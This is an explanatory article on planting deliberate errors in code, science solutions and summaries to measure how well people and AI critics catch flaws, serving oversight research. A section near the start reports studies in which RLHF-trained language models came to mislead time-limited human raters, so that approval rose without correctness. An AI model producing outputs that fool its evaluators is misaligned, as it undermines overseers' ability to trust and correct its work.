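# How researchers plant errors in model outputs and grade their subtlety

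## What is a planted error, and why do researchers plant them?

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to an otherwise sound piece of work, recording where it is and what is wrong. Researchers plant errors in programs, proofs and factual answers to study how well people and AI systems check AI-written work. They give the altered work to a checker and count how many of the errors the checker finds. They plant errors because a checker's approval alone does not show whether the work was sound or the checker missed something.

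A short program makes the difficulty concrete. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reproduce an answer from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file lies inside the directory `/safedir`. With shortened names, the heart of the answer looks like this:

```python
file_path = os.path.abspath(path)
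safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
if not file_path.startswith(safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError()
```

The code works out the file's full path and continues only if that path starts with `/safedir`. The check looks right, but `startswith` compares characters rather than directories, so the function also opens `/safedir_private/passwords.txt`. It also follows symbolic links (files that point to other files) out of the safe directory. Anyone who can choose the path can therefore read files that the function was supposed to protect.

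Suppose a rater (a person who judges outputs) reads and approves these lines. The researcher who collects the ratings sees the same approval they would have seen if the code had been correct.

A second opinion helps only a little. McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless", and gave them to a critic, which is a language model that reads an output and describes its flaws. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that it had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate round without critiques, a second rater marked a "flawless" answer down that far only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so comparing the two percentages does not measure how much a critique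 helps people find flaws. The results do show that first raters missed some flaws, but not how many flaws both the rater and the critic missed.

This matters most when developers use ratings to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's judgments of outputs, train a second model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If raters approve the path check above, training rewards it. Training may also favour the flaws that raters are worst at spotting.

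Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program it wrote, and compared outputs from before and after RLHF. After RLHF, approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while their correctness barely changed. In one of the story experiments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

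The size of that effect is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training runs had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. When they fixed this in one experiment and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other data. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top rating from evaluators, while weasel words, unverified claims and similar faults became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark.

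### Supplying the missing answer

Wen and colleagues could count wrong approvals because they had a way to check answers without relying on their raters. Annotators without a time limit had already determined the answers to the story questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 automatic tests. Most of what people ask a language model to write has no established answer or set of tests to check it against, and paying experts to check every output is too expensive at scale.

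Planting an error avoids this problem by starting from correct code. A researcher takes a version of the path function that correctly resolves symbolic links and compares whole directory names. She replaces the comparison with `startswith` and records the line she changed and the consequence. If a rater then approves the function, she knows exactly what the rater missed. GPT-4's original mistake, by contrast, is a natural error, which is one that a model or a person made without being asked to.

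The basic measure is the detection rate, the share of attempts in which a rater or critic identifies the planted error itself. If forty raters read the altered function and ten point out that it lets in neighbouring directories, the detection rate for that error is 25%.

McAleese and colleagues, who paid contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code, also did so to help train critics. The training required people to judge which of several critiques of an answer was best, and they found this hard when the answer was unaltered. Many unaltered answers contain nothing seriously wrong. When there is a flaw, the person comparing critiques may not notice that all of them missed it, may be unable to check an obscure complaint, and may prefer the better-written critique. With a planted bug on record, people can check whether each critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with one another much more about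 this than about whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

Besides recording the errors they plant, researchers mix in clean controls, which are outputs without a planted error. Without these controls, a rater could get a perfect score by rejecting every output. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of programming problems, 325 with a flawed solution and 325 with a correct one. A rater who rejected all 650 solutions would catch every flaw but also raise 325 false alarms.

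A checker's high detection rate means little unless we also know how often it objects to sound work, and false alarms are common. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning in which a model argued for a moral verdict. They reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, even in chains with no planted error. Some apparently took their disagreement with the conclusion as a sign that the reasoning must be faulty. McAleese and colleagues found a related weakness in critic models. The models that invented more bugs also caught more of the real ones, as one would expect, because a longer list of complaints is likely to include more real bugs.

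### Finding the flaw and rejecting the output

For the detection rate, an error counts as detected only if the rater identifies it. A low grade for the output is not enough. For example, a rater might reject the path function because it has too few comments. The verdict is correct, but the rater has missed the security hole and would approve a version with more comments and the same hole.

Checkers often reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. For the programming problems in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected GPT-4 explanations that correctly judged whether a solution was sound or flawed. Human programmers found something wrong in 323 of the 648 explanations. Some of the explanations came from prompts that told GPT-4 which side to argue, so this is not a clean measure of its own judgment, but it does show that a correct verdict guarantees little about the reasoning behind it.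 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) measures this more directly. Reviewers examined cases in which a weak model, acting as judge, had correctly rejected a wrong answer. They classed 30–75% of those rejections, depending on the format, as "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify the decision.

An experiment on mathematical solutions suggests that such a judge may instead be reacting to a mismatch between the final answer and the work before it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested three model judges on damaged solutions. When the experimenters changed only the final number, acceptance by two of the judges fell to 18% and 34%. When they damaged the reasoning but left the final answer correct, acceptance hardly changed. When they carried the wrong number through the whole solution to match the ending, the two judges' acceptance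 rose to 25% and 54%, even though more of the reasoning was now wrong. If the experimenters had planted only wrong final numbers, those two judges would have seemed able to check mathematical reasoning.

### Validity, subtlety and severity

Planted errors differ in validity, subtlety and severity, which are easy to confuse. Validity is whether the planted change makes the output wrong. Subtlety is how hard the error is for a stated group of raters to notice under stated conditions. Severity is how much harm or wrongness the error causes if nobody notices it.

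The `startswith` comparison in the path function is a subtle and grave error because it looks like a correct check but exposes private files. A misspelling in the message the function shows when it refuses a file, such as "acess dneied", would be obvious and trivial, since nearly every reader would see it and it would do almost no harm.

A subtle change that is not an error causes problems for a study. Suppose someone deletes the call to `abspath` around `"/safedir"`, believing that this breaks the check. On a Linux machine it breaks nothing, because `/safedir` is already a full path and the call returns it unchanged. A rater who doesn't report the deletion is right, but researchers who have recorded it as a planted error will count a miss. Since raters will almost never report it, the researchers will class it among their most subtle errors. Invalid errors like this are therefore concentrated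 at the difficult end of the scale, which researchers care about most.

The same distinctions apply to errors planted in prose. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test models as reviewers. One edit changes "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" in the abstract or introduction but leaves the true value in the results section. The exaggeration is mild, and a reader can notice it only by comparing the two places. Another edit changes a statement that the training and test data do not overlap to say that they are the same, which would undermine the whole evaluation if true. A third adds "(p = 0.08)" to a claim that one method "significantly outperforms" another, so the sentence contradicts itself under the usual 5% threshold. The same edit would not create an error in a paper that stated a 10% threshold, so the validity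 of a planted error depends on the surrounding document as well as on the changed words.

Researchers have to specify the raters and conditions when they describe how subtle an error is, because both vary so much between studies. Wen and colleagues gave their subjects ten minutes per program. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of around fifty minutes and could run the program and look things up. Most people may miss a bug in ten minutes that few would miss in fifty.

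Researchers can't learn who checks better from errors that are too easy or too hard to find. If novices find 98% of the planted errors and experts find 99%, the study has a ceiling effect, and if they find 1% and 2%, it has a floor effect.

### Error seeding in the 1970s

The method comes from software testing. In a 1971 book on the psychology of programming, Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known bugs in programs to train programmers and measure how well they tested. He took the idea from radar stations, where fake aircraft on the screen kept operators alert and showed how many they missed. Soon afterwards, Harlan Mills of IBM suggested using planted bugs to estimate how many real ones a program still contained, a technique that became known as error seeding.

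*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the arithmetic to wildlife research. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Bugs seeded in a program correspond to the marked fish.

Suppose a team seeds 20 bugs and gives the program to a tester who does not know which they are. The tester finds 45 bugs, of which 15 are seeded and 30 are not. The tester has thus found 15 of 20 seeded bugs, or 75%. If the tester has also found 75% of the unseeded bugs, then the 30 on the list are three quarters of the total, the program had about 40 unseeded bugs to begin with, and about 10 remain. The 1977 report writes the estimate as

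N = s × t / c

where s is the number of bugs the tester found, t the number seeded, and c the number of seeded bugs among those found. Here N = 45 × 20 / 15 = 60. That total includes the 20 seeded bugs, and subtracting them gives 40 again.

Such estimates can change a lot with one more or one fewer marked bug when the counts are small. In an example from the report, a program contains 100 bugs, 20 of them marked, and a tester finds 25. If 5 of the 25 are marked, the formula gives exactly 100. With 4 it gives 125, and with 6 it gives about 83.

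More seeding and more testing can reduce that kind of error, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that seeded and unseeded bugs are equally easy to find. Cameron (2013) writes in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the share of seeded faults found can stand for the effectiveness of testing as a whole only if the seeded faults are representative of actual ones. The 1977 report concedes that equal ease "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", since some bugs are found at once and others elude everyone. If the tester in the example above finds only half of the unseeded bugs, the 30 on the list come from a total of 60, so 30 remain instead of the 10 the formula predicted.

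Studies of AI output mostly use planted errors as Weinberg did, to measure the checker. But assuming that a checker that catches 75% of planted errors would also catch 75% of natural ones relies on Mills's assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs they planted were harder for people to catch than natural bugs that a rater had already caught once. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), however, automated reviewers of scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

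## How do people plant errors by hand?

Researchers can hire people, called tamperers, to plant errors. Breaking a program so that a competent reader overlooks the damage takes more skill than just breaking it, and the researcher needs a way to check whether the tamperer has succeeded.

### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI designed a procedure for planting errors in code, which Recchia and colleagues later followed in outline for science questions. To train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, they needed many buggy answers. They started from the questions and answers that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and cut each one down to its largest block of code, which was usually short.

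The path function from the previous section can show what a contractor does with such an answer. A correct version of the check might read:

```python
file_path = os.path.realpath(path)
safe_dir = os.path.realpath("/safedir")
if os.path.commonpath([file_path, safe_dir]) != safe_dir:
    raise FileAccessError()
```

Here `realpath` resolves symbolic links and `commonpath` compares whole directory names. The contractor wants an edit that leaves the code looking sound, so she might change `realpath` to `abspath` in the first line. `abspath` works out a full path without following links, so a link inside `/safedir` that points to a password file elsewhere would then pass the check.

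Next she explains the bug as if she had found it while reviewing someone else's code. She might write that `abspath` does not resolve symbolic links, so a link in the safe directory can open files outside it, and that `realpath` would fix the problem. Her note serves as both a record of the error and an example of the critique the researchers would like a model to write.

She then tests the bug on a critic. A language model's output can vary, so the critic may mention the links in one critique and overlook them in another. The instructions asked contractors to verify that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This test is lenient, since a bug the critic catches twice still passes, and McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce it. They report that the bugs nevertheless became noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team, but they don't quantify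 the improvement. The research team's experience is the better evidence, because bugs chosen for escaping a critic will tend to be hard for that critic.

The researchers also updated the critic twice while the work was under way, so contractors did not all face the same test. Some had to get their bugs past ordinary ChatGPT and others past an early version of CriticGPT.

In the last step, the contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by language models and one made from her own notes. She scores each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it points out the planted bug, misses any other serious problem, or contains nitpicks or invented problems. If she planted several bugs, she scores the critiques on each one separately. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique to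 be better than their own. When the researchers evaluated the finished critics, they therefore made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

### Human reviewers and critics on the same bugs

McAleese and colleagues held back some of the planted bugs and gave the altered code to critic models and people. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically took about fifty minutes per review. They could turn down a task but did so only 4% of the time, mostly because the task was broken or not in English.

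Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing their source preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because it had trained on bugs from the same tampering procedure. That advantage cannot explain its whole lead over the human reviewers, since ordinary ChatGPT had no such training and still beat them. The selection of bugs should, if anything, have hurt the models, because contractors had looked for bugs that a critic model would miss, and the procedure did not test whether human reviewers would miss them too.

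McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques in detail to find out why the reviewers did worse. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in knowledge, for example about a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. If they are right about the order, the reviewers did worse partly because of how much they chose to write, rather than what they were able to spot. Asking them for longer lists might raise their detection rate, but would probably also produce more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues also say that some people could surely outperform the models. They claim only that their reviewers were representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used in production.

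Pairs of raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a description of the planted bug than when they judged critiques of ordinary low-rated answers without a description. The description may not explain all of the difference, because the two sets of answers contain different kinds of errors.

A training experiment suggests that agreement among raters matters. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons between critiques of unaltered code. In an automated evaluation, these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters made the training data too noisy, but they did not test that explanation separately.

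### Flawed solutions to science questions

A tamperer can run altered code to see whether it still works. A written solution to a graduate-level chemistry question can't be tested this way, so the tamperer has to know the subject well enough to see which steps the answer depends on. They also have to predict what someone who knows less will believe.

Recchia and colleagues hired 20 experts to create GPQA Diamond Plus, one of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*. Seventeen of the experts had completed a PhD in a field relevant to their questions. The dataset builds on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics whose answers are meant to be hard to find by searching the web.

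The experts worked from drafts written by a version of GPT-4. For each question, the model restated the question author's explanation of the correct answer as numbered steps and wrote a second solution arguing for a wrong answer. The experts checked the correct solution and, where they could, made the flawed one's errors subtler.

The instructions said that the flawed solution should convince a person with limited training in the sciences of the wrong answer, even if that person had time to look up formulas and definitions on the internet and a calculator to check the arithmetic. Ideally it would also mislead people with some training in the field. These requirements rule out many easy errors, such as a misquoted formula or a slip in multiplication, because a reader could catch them by looking up the formula or redoing the arithmetic. An expert might instead use a correct formula in a situation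 where its assumptions do not hold, which a reader can discover only by understanding the formula.

The experts also had to make the first error clear enough that other specialists would ideally point to the same step, and they recorded that step's number.

The experts changed 165 of the 198 flawed drafts and accepted the other 33. Recchia and colleagues later marked seven questions as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the question authors, which left 191. The experts revised or rewrote only 45 of the 191 correct solutions, so GPT-4 was apparently better at restating a sound argument than at writing a deceptive one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the instructions encouraged experts to improve the flawed drafts even when they already contained a usable error.

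The researchers changed the answer choices in 19 cases, most often because the expert could not write an adequate deceptive argument with the original choices. An error planted in a multiple-choice solution has to lead to one of a few fixed answers, and sometimes none of them is plausible enough.

Recchia and colleagues did not test whether the flawed solutions fool non-experts, citing the cost and difficulty of finding more people. They report no human results for this dataset, so although the experts tried to make the errors subtle for the intended reader, no one measured how subtle they are.

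They tested five language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models identified the expert's first error in between 31% (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and 65% (Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini classed 96% of the flawed solutions as flawed but identified the recorded error in only 62%. It also rejected over 40% of the correct solutions, which makes the 96% less impressive.

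Some of the apparent misses may come from the experts' records. Recchia and colleagues gave a language model the correct and flawed solutions, labeled as such, and prompted it to describe the first error in the flawed one. Its description matched the expert's in only 74% of cases, as graded by another model. Recchia and colleagues point out that a deceptive solution can contain claims that are misleading but technically true. Readers may reasonably disagree about whether such a claim counts as the first error. The experts' two instructions therefore conflict, because the more gradually a solution goes wrong, the harder it is to identify the first error.

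### Misleading summaries

Writing a misleading summary of an ordinary text takes less specialist knowledge, because everything the tamperer needs is in the text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had contractors read a short story, an encyclopedia entry or a web article and write questions about aspects of it, such as the story's setting. They then answered their own questions with summaries of up to a paragraph. For some questions, they wrote both an honest summary and a deliberately misleading one.

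A misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to confirm. The instructions suggested that contractors contradict a part of the text that was hard to find or only implied. For example, if a story mentions only once that a letter arrived the day after a funeral, the summary could say the widow read it before the service. The instructions also suggested leaving out an important detail that was easy to overlook. Every sentence in such a summary may be true, so a reader who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong.

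Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to plant severe flaws of various kinds. The contractors also wrote down the criticisms a careful reader should make, usually one per summary.

Other contractors, who had not seen the text before, then looked for flaws with no time limit. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques written by a language model. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged whether the readers had found the intended flaw. Readers working alone found it 27% of the time, and those with the critiques found it 45% of the time, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

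People who saw the model's critiques reported more flaws in every kind of summary, but they might simply have been accepting bad suggestions. They also found a higher share of the planted flaws on record, which is harder to explain that way. In addition, the writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of critiques to be valid in both groups, 73% without the model's help and 71% with it.

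The detection rate of 27% seems low, which may be partly due to the experiment's design. Readers had the text in front of them and as much time as they wanted, but Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much as they needed to write their critiques. The researchers also chose longer texts to make the effect of the model's help easier to see. A flaw that depends on one detail in a long story is easy to miss under those conditions, and readers who had to study the whole text first might have done considerably better.

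The readers also found flaws that nobody had planted. Those working alone made an average of 0.18 criticisms per summary that the summary's writer had not had in mind but accepted as valid, and those with help made 0.24. If a study counts only the recorded error, a reader who reports a different real flaw gets no credit. Tampered code has the same problem, since ChatGPT's answer may have contained a bug before the contractor changed it. Researchers have to check the rest of the output before they can say the planted error is its only flaw.

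### What the work costs

McAleese and colleagues do not report what they paid for a planted bug, but collecting the data took several months. The total and average lengths they give imply that people wrote about 7,300 of the critiques in the training data. A second, more experienced contractor checked a random sample of the comparison tasks, covering a median of 14% of each contractor's work.

Measuring how hard the errors are to find can take longer than planting them. If ten people each review 100 planted bugs, and each review takes fifty minutes, the reviews take about 830 hours. This helps explain why McAleese and colleagues tested new bugs on a critic model, which can quickly read the code three times, rather than on people. The drawback is that the bugs that are hard for a model to find may differ from those that are hard for people.

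Researchers can save some labour by having the contractor who plants a bug also judge whether a critique has found it, since she already understands the code. But combining tasks in this way also led to contractors rating their own critiques. Saunders and colleagues likewise relied on the writers of misleading summaries to decide whether readers had found the intended flaws, and assumed that those flaws were valid.

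### Differences between tamperers

Tamperers differ in what they know, and they can plant only errors they understand. McAleese and colleagues noticed that some of their reviewers did not know the Python libraries used in the code. The tamperers were contractors too, and someone who has never used a library is unlikely to think of a subtle way to misuse it. Recchia and colleagues reassigned a science question when an expert reported knowing too little about its subject.

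Tamperers probably also have favourite errors. A contractor who finds that the critic often overlooks a certain kind of bug has a reason to plant it again, since that is quicker than inventing a new one. McAleese and colleagues do not compare their contractors, but CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which suggests that those bugs covered a limited range. Asking for different kinds of flaws, as Saunders and colleagues did, can counter such habits if tamperers follow the instruction.

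These habits affect how much a set of planted errors can tell a researcher. Suppose 10 tamperers plant 20 bugs each. If bugs by the same person tend to be similarly hard to find, the 200 bugs carry less information about planted bugs in general than 200 bugs by 200 different people would. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the equivalent number of independent bugs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

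where n is the total number of bugs, m the number planted by each person, and ρ the correlation in difficulty between two bugs by the same person. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is 200 / 2.9, or about 69. Asking the same ten people for another 200 bugs would raise it only to about 82, whereas hiring ten more people to plant 20 each would double it to about 138. A researcher can estimate ρ only if the records show who planted each bug and several people planted more than one.

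## How do fixed rules plant errors in code and factual text?

A mutation rule is a fixed instruction for a small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A computer can apply the rule wherever it fits, record each place, and reproduce exactly the same errors later, whereas two tamperers given the same program will usually break it in different ways. Software testers developed such rules in the 1970s to check how good their tests were, and researchers who study language models later wrote similar rules for prose.

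### Mutation testing

Mutation testing uses fixed rules to plant errors in code. It goes back to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971, though most people trace it to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). A tester starts with a program that passes all its tests. A rule makes one small change to the program, which produces a "mutant", and the tester runs the same tests on the mutant. A test "kills" the mutant if it gives a different result than before. A mutant that survives points to a mistake the tests would miss, so the tester adds a test that kills it.

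The mutation score is the detection rate of a set of tests:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original program, since no test can kill them.

A program can be wrong in more ways than anyone could list, but the rules produce only the smallest mistakes. DeMillo and colleagues justified this restriction with two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a few small edits would repair them. The coupling effect is that tests which catch all the simple errors in a program will also catch the complex ones.

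Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) argue in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that if a competent programmer wrote a program, either it or some program close to it is correct. A tester who could rule out every close program would therefore know that the original was correct. There are too many close programs to rule out one by one, but if the coupling effect holds, the tester only needs to rule out the closest ones, which are the mutants.

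Budd and colleagues proved that this works for decision tables, which are simple programs that list combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions to take for each. Under their assumptions, a set of inputs that kills every mutant with one changed entry also distinguishes the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that each combination leads to a different set of actions. Without it, the result can fail. They give an example of two tables that produce the same actions on a set of inputs that kills every mutant of the first table, but different actions on another input.

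For ordinary programs, the support comes from experiments. Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, describe work by Jeff Offutt on a few small programs. Tests that killed the mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three. This evidence is limited because Offutt made each complex error by combining simple ones in the same program. A programmer who has misunderstood the task may write something that no short series of small edits would produce.

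### Three rules applied to a binary search

Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and then discarding the half that cannot contain the number. It repeats this until it finds the number or has nothing left to search. In Python:

```python
def search(a, x):
    lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1
    while lo <= hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] == x:
            return mid
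        if a[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
        else:
            hi = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The function returns the number's position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing. Suppose all the tests use the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70. The function checks 40 first and then, if necessary, 20 or 60. It checks 10, 30, 50 or 70 only when that number is the only one left.

| Rule | Change | Searches that expose it |
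|---|---|---|
| Deleted statement | remove `return mid` | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Operator | `a[mid] < x` becomes `a[mid] > x` | 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 |
| Boundary | `lo <= hi` becomes `lo < hi` | 10, 30, 50, 70 |

Without `return mid`, the function passes over the target and always returns −1. (Python needs a placeholder in its place, but the placeholder does nothing.) With the operator reversed, the function discards the wrong half of the list and can find only 40, which it checks before discarding anything. The boundary change makes the function stop with one item still unchecked.

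Searches for missing numbers expose none of these changes, because all three mutants fail by returning −1, which is the right answer when the number isn't there. Someone who tested the function only with 15, 45 and 99 would kill no mutants.

Many tools also have a rule that changes constants. It could make `lo` start at 1 instead of 0, so the function never looks at the first item. Only a search for 10 would expose this mutant. In a list of a thousand numbers, only one successful search in a thousand would expose it.

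### Why some mutants survive most tests

A test kills a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change alters the program's internal state, and the altered state affects the result. Tests kill many mutants as soon as they run the changed line, according to *Killing Stubborn Mutants with Symbolic Execution* (2020). The few that survive, called stubborn mutants, do so because most inputs leave the state unaltered or because later code keeps the altered state from affecting the result.

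The binary search shows both causes. The boundary change matters only when `lo` and `hi` are equal, and a search for 40 ends before that happens. The changed constant gives `lo` a wrong value in every search, but in a search for 60, the function replaces it with the correct value, 4, after checking 40.

A researcher can find stubborn mutants by running the existing tests and keeping the mutants that no test detects. Some of these may behave exactly like the original code, so to confirm that a mutant differs, she still needs an input that kills it. *Killing Stubborn Mutants* presents a tool that looks for such inputs with symbolic execution, a technique that treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to a given result.

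Other researchers select mutants by comparing them with one another. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) defines one mutant as subsuming another if every input that kills the first also kills the second. With the seven-number list, the changed constant subsumes the other three mutants, because a search for 10 kills all four. Researchers keep the mutants that no other mutant subsumes, not counting mutants killed by exactly the same inputs, and call them subsuming mutants. Tests that kill all the subsuming mutants also kill every other mutant that can be killed.

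*Cerebro* (2021) points out that leaving the easier mutants in can make tests look better than they are. If the only test is a search for 20, it kills the deleted statement and the reversed operator, which gives a mutation score of two out of four. The only subsuming mutant survives, so a score based on subsuming mutants would be zero. Large sets of mutants also contain a lot of repetition. Jia and Harman cite experiments in which a random tenth of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set in mutation score.

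Whether one mutant subsumes another depends on the inputs. In the list 10, 20, the function checks 10 first, so a search for 10 exposes the changed constant but not the boundary change or the reversed operator. A researcher who determines subsumption from a few tests may therefore discard a mutant that other inputs would show to be independent.

A mutant that is hard for tests to expose may be easy for a reader to spot. A Python programmer would probably notice `lo = 1`, because lists start at position 0. The boundary change is easier for tests to catch but may be harder for a reader to see, because some correct versions of binary search use `lo < hi` and define `hi` differently. So researchers who want errors that are hard for raters to spot can't rely on test results to choose them.

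### Swapping names, numbers and negations

In factual text, a rule can swap a name, date or number for another, or turn a statement into its opposite. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used errors planted by such rules to train FactCC, a model that judges whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the article, because paying people to label enough examples would have cost too much. The researchers studied errors in summaries written by language models and found that most involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while negations and violations of common sense were rarer. They wrote rules for all of these except violations of common sense.

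Each example starts as a sentence copied from a news article, so it agrees with the article. Software finds the names, numbers and dates in both, and a rule replaces one in the sentence with another of the same kind from the article. In one example, a debt of "$12.6million" becomes "$3.45million". Another rule adds or removes "not" after a verb such as "was", which turns "Snow was predicted" into "Snow wasn't predicted". A pronoun rule might replace "his" with "your".

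The researchers also paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and labeled the paraphrases as correct. Otherwise, the model could have learned to reject any sentence that differed from the article's wording. The training set had 1,003,355 examples, about half of them false.

Kryściński and colleagues then tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real machine-written summaries that they had labeled by hand. It reached 74% accuracy with true and false sentences weighted equally, so that guessing would score 50%. Two models trained on existing datasets for the related tasks of logical entailment and fact-checking scored about 52%. FactCC had evidently learned something about natural errors from those made by simple rules. Most of its remaining mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce with a rule.

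Swaps can also produce nonsense. The FactCC rules put people, places and institutions in one group, so "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A reader can see something is wrong without opening the article. *CLIFF* (2021) avoids this by swapping only names of the same type. In a sentence about an owl found in Flintshire, its rule replaces "Flintshire" with "Bettisfield", another place in the article. The new sentence reads naturally, so a reader has to check the article to catch the error.

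Even then, the rule picks a replacement at random, whereas natural errors often stay close to the truth. One summary that Kryściński and colleagues reproduce dates the development of the video game Space Invaders to 1970, while the article gives "the late 1970's". A random number from the same article would probably be easier to reject.

Later work suggests that many rule-made errors are too easy to distinguish good models from one another. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), models had to choose a correct summary over one altered by the FactCC rules. With one scoring method, 14 models chose correctly at least 99% of the time when the rule had swapped a pronoun. Swapped numbers were the hardest for most of them, but the lowest score was still 85%. Choosing between two versions is easier than finding an error in a single text,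 so these figures are not detection rates. They still show a ceiling effect, even though the models are now several years old.

Two surveys of summarization research describe other limits. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) argues that training on rule-made errors holds checkers back because rules can hardly imitate every type of factual error. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) says that FactCC fails on summaries that heavily reword the article. This may be because its training examples began as sentences copied from the articles.

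### When rules are useful

Fixed rules take little effort to apply, and they make it easy to compare studies. Another team can apply the same rules to new outputs and know that any difference in detection rates does not come from having different people plant the errors. The computer also records exactly what it changed and where, so nobody has to reconstruct the error from a contractor's notes.

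Researchers can also decide how many errors of each type to plant. Suppose a checker catches 90% of negations and 50% of swapped numbers. Its overall detection rate is 70% on a set split evenly between the two. If swapped numbers are four times as common as negations in real outputs, the rate for that mix is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%. Researchers can make this correction only if they have planted enough errors of each type to estimate both rates.

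The weakness of rules is that they apply regardless of what the output is for. A rule could delete the call to `realpath` in the path function from the earlier sections, but it would also delete calls whose removal crashes the program. The contractor who replaced `realpath` with `abspath`, by contrast, knew that the two functions treat links differently and that this mattered for security. Conceptual errors, such as solving a slightly different problem from the one the user described, are even harder to write as rules because they often affect many lines.

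### Letting a language model choose the change

A language model can read the program before choosing what to change. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, compared five models with mutmut, a Python tool that applies fixed rules. They used two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in which each problem came with a few basic tests and a much larger extended set. The researchers gave each model the problem, a correct solution and the basic tests, and told it to plant a subtle bug that those tests would miss. An altered program, or mutant, counted as a success if it passed every basic test and failed at least one extended test.

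The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems (88%) and 299 of the 378 MBPP problems (79%). Only 4.4% of mutmut's mutants on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP met the same standard. Most of the other mutants failed a basic test or did not run properly.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The model wrote one mutant per problem, while mutmut applied its rules wherever they fitted and made about 17 per HumanEval problem, and a researcher can discard the failures automatically. In total, mutmut produced 126 successful mutants on HumanEval to the model's 144, and 195 on MBPP to the model's 299. Each of the model's successes also came from a different problem, whereas several of mutmut's could come from the same one.

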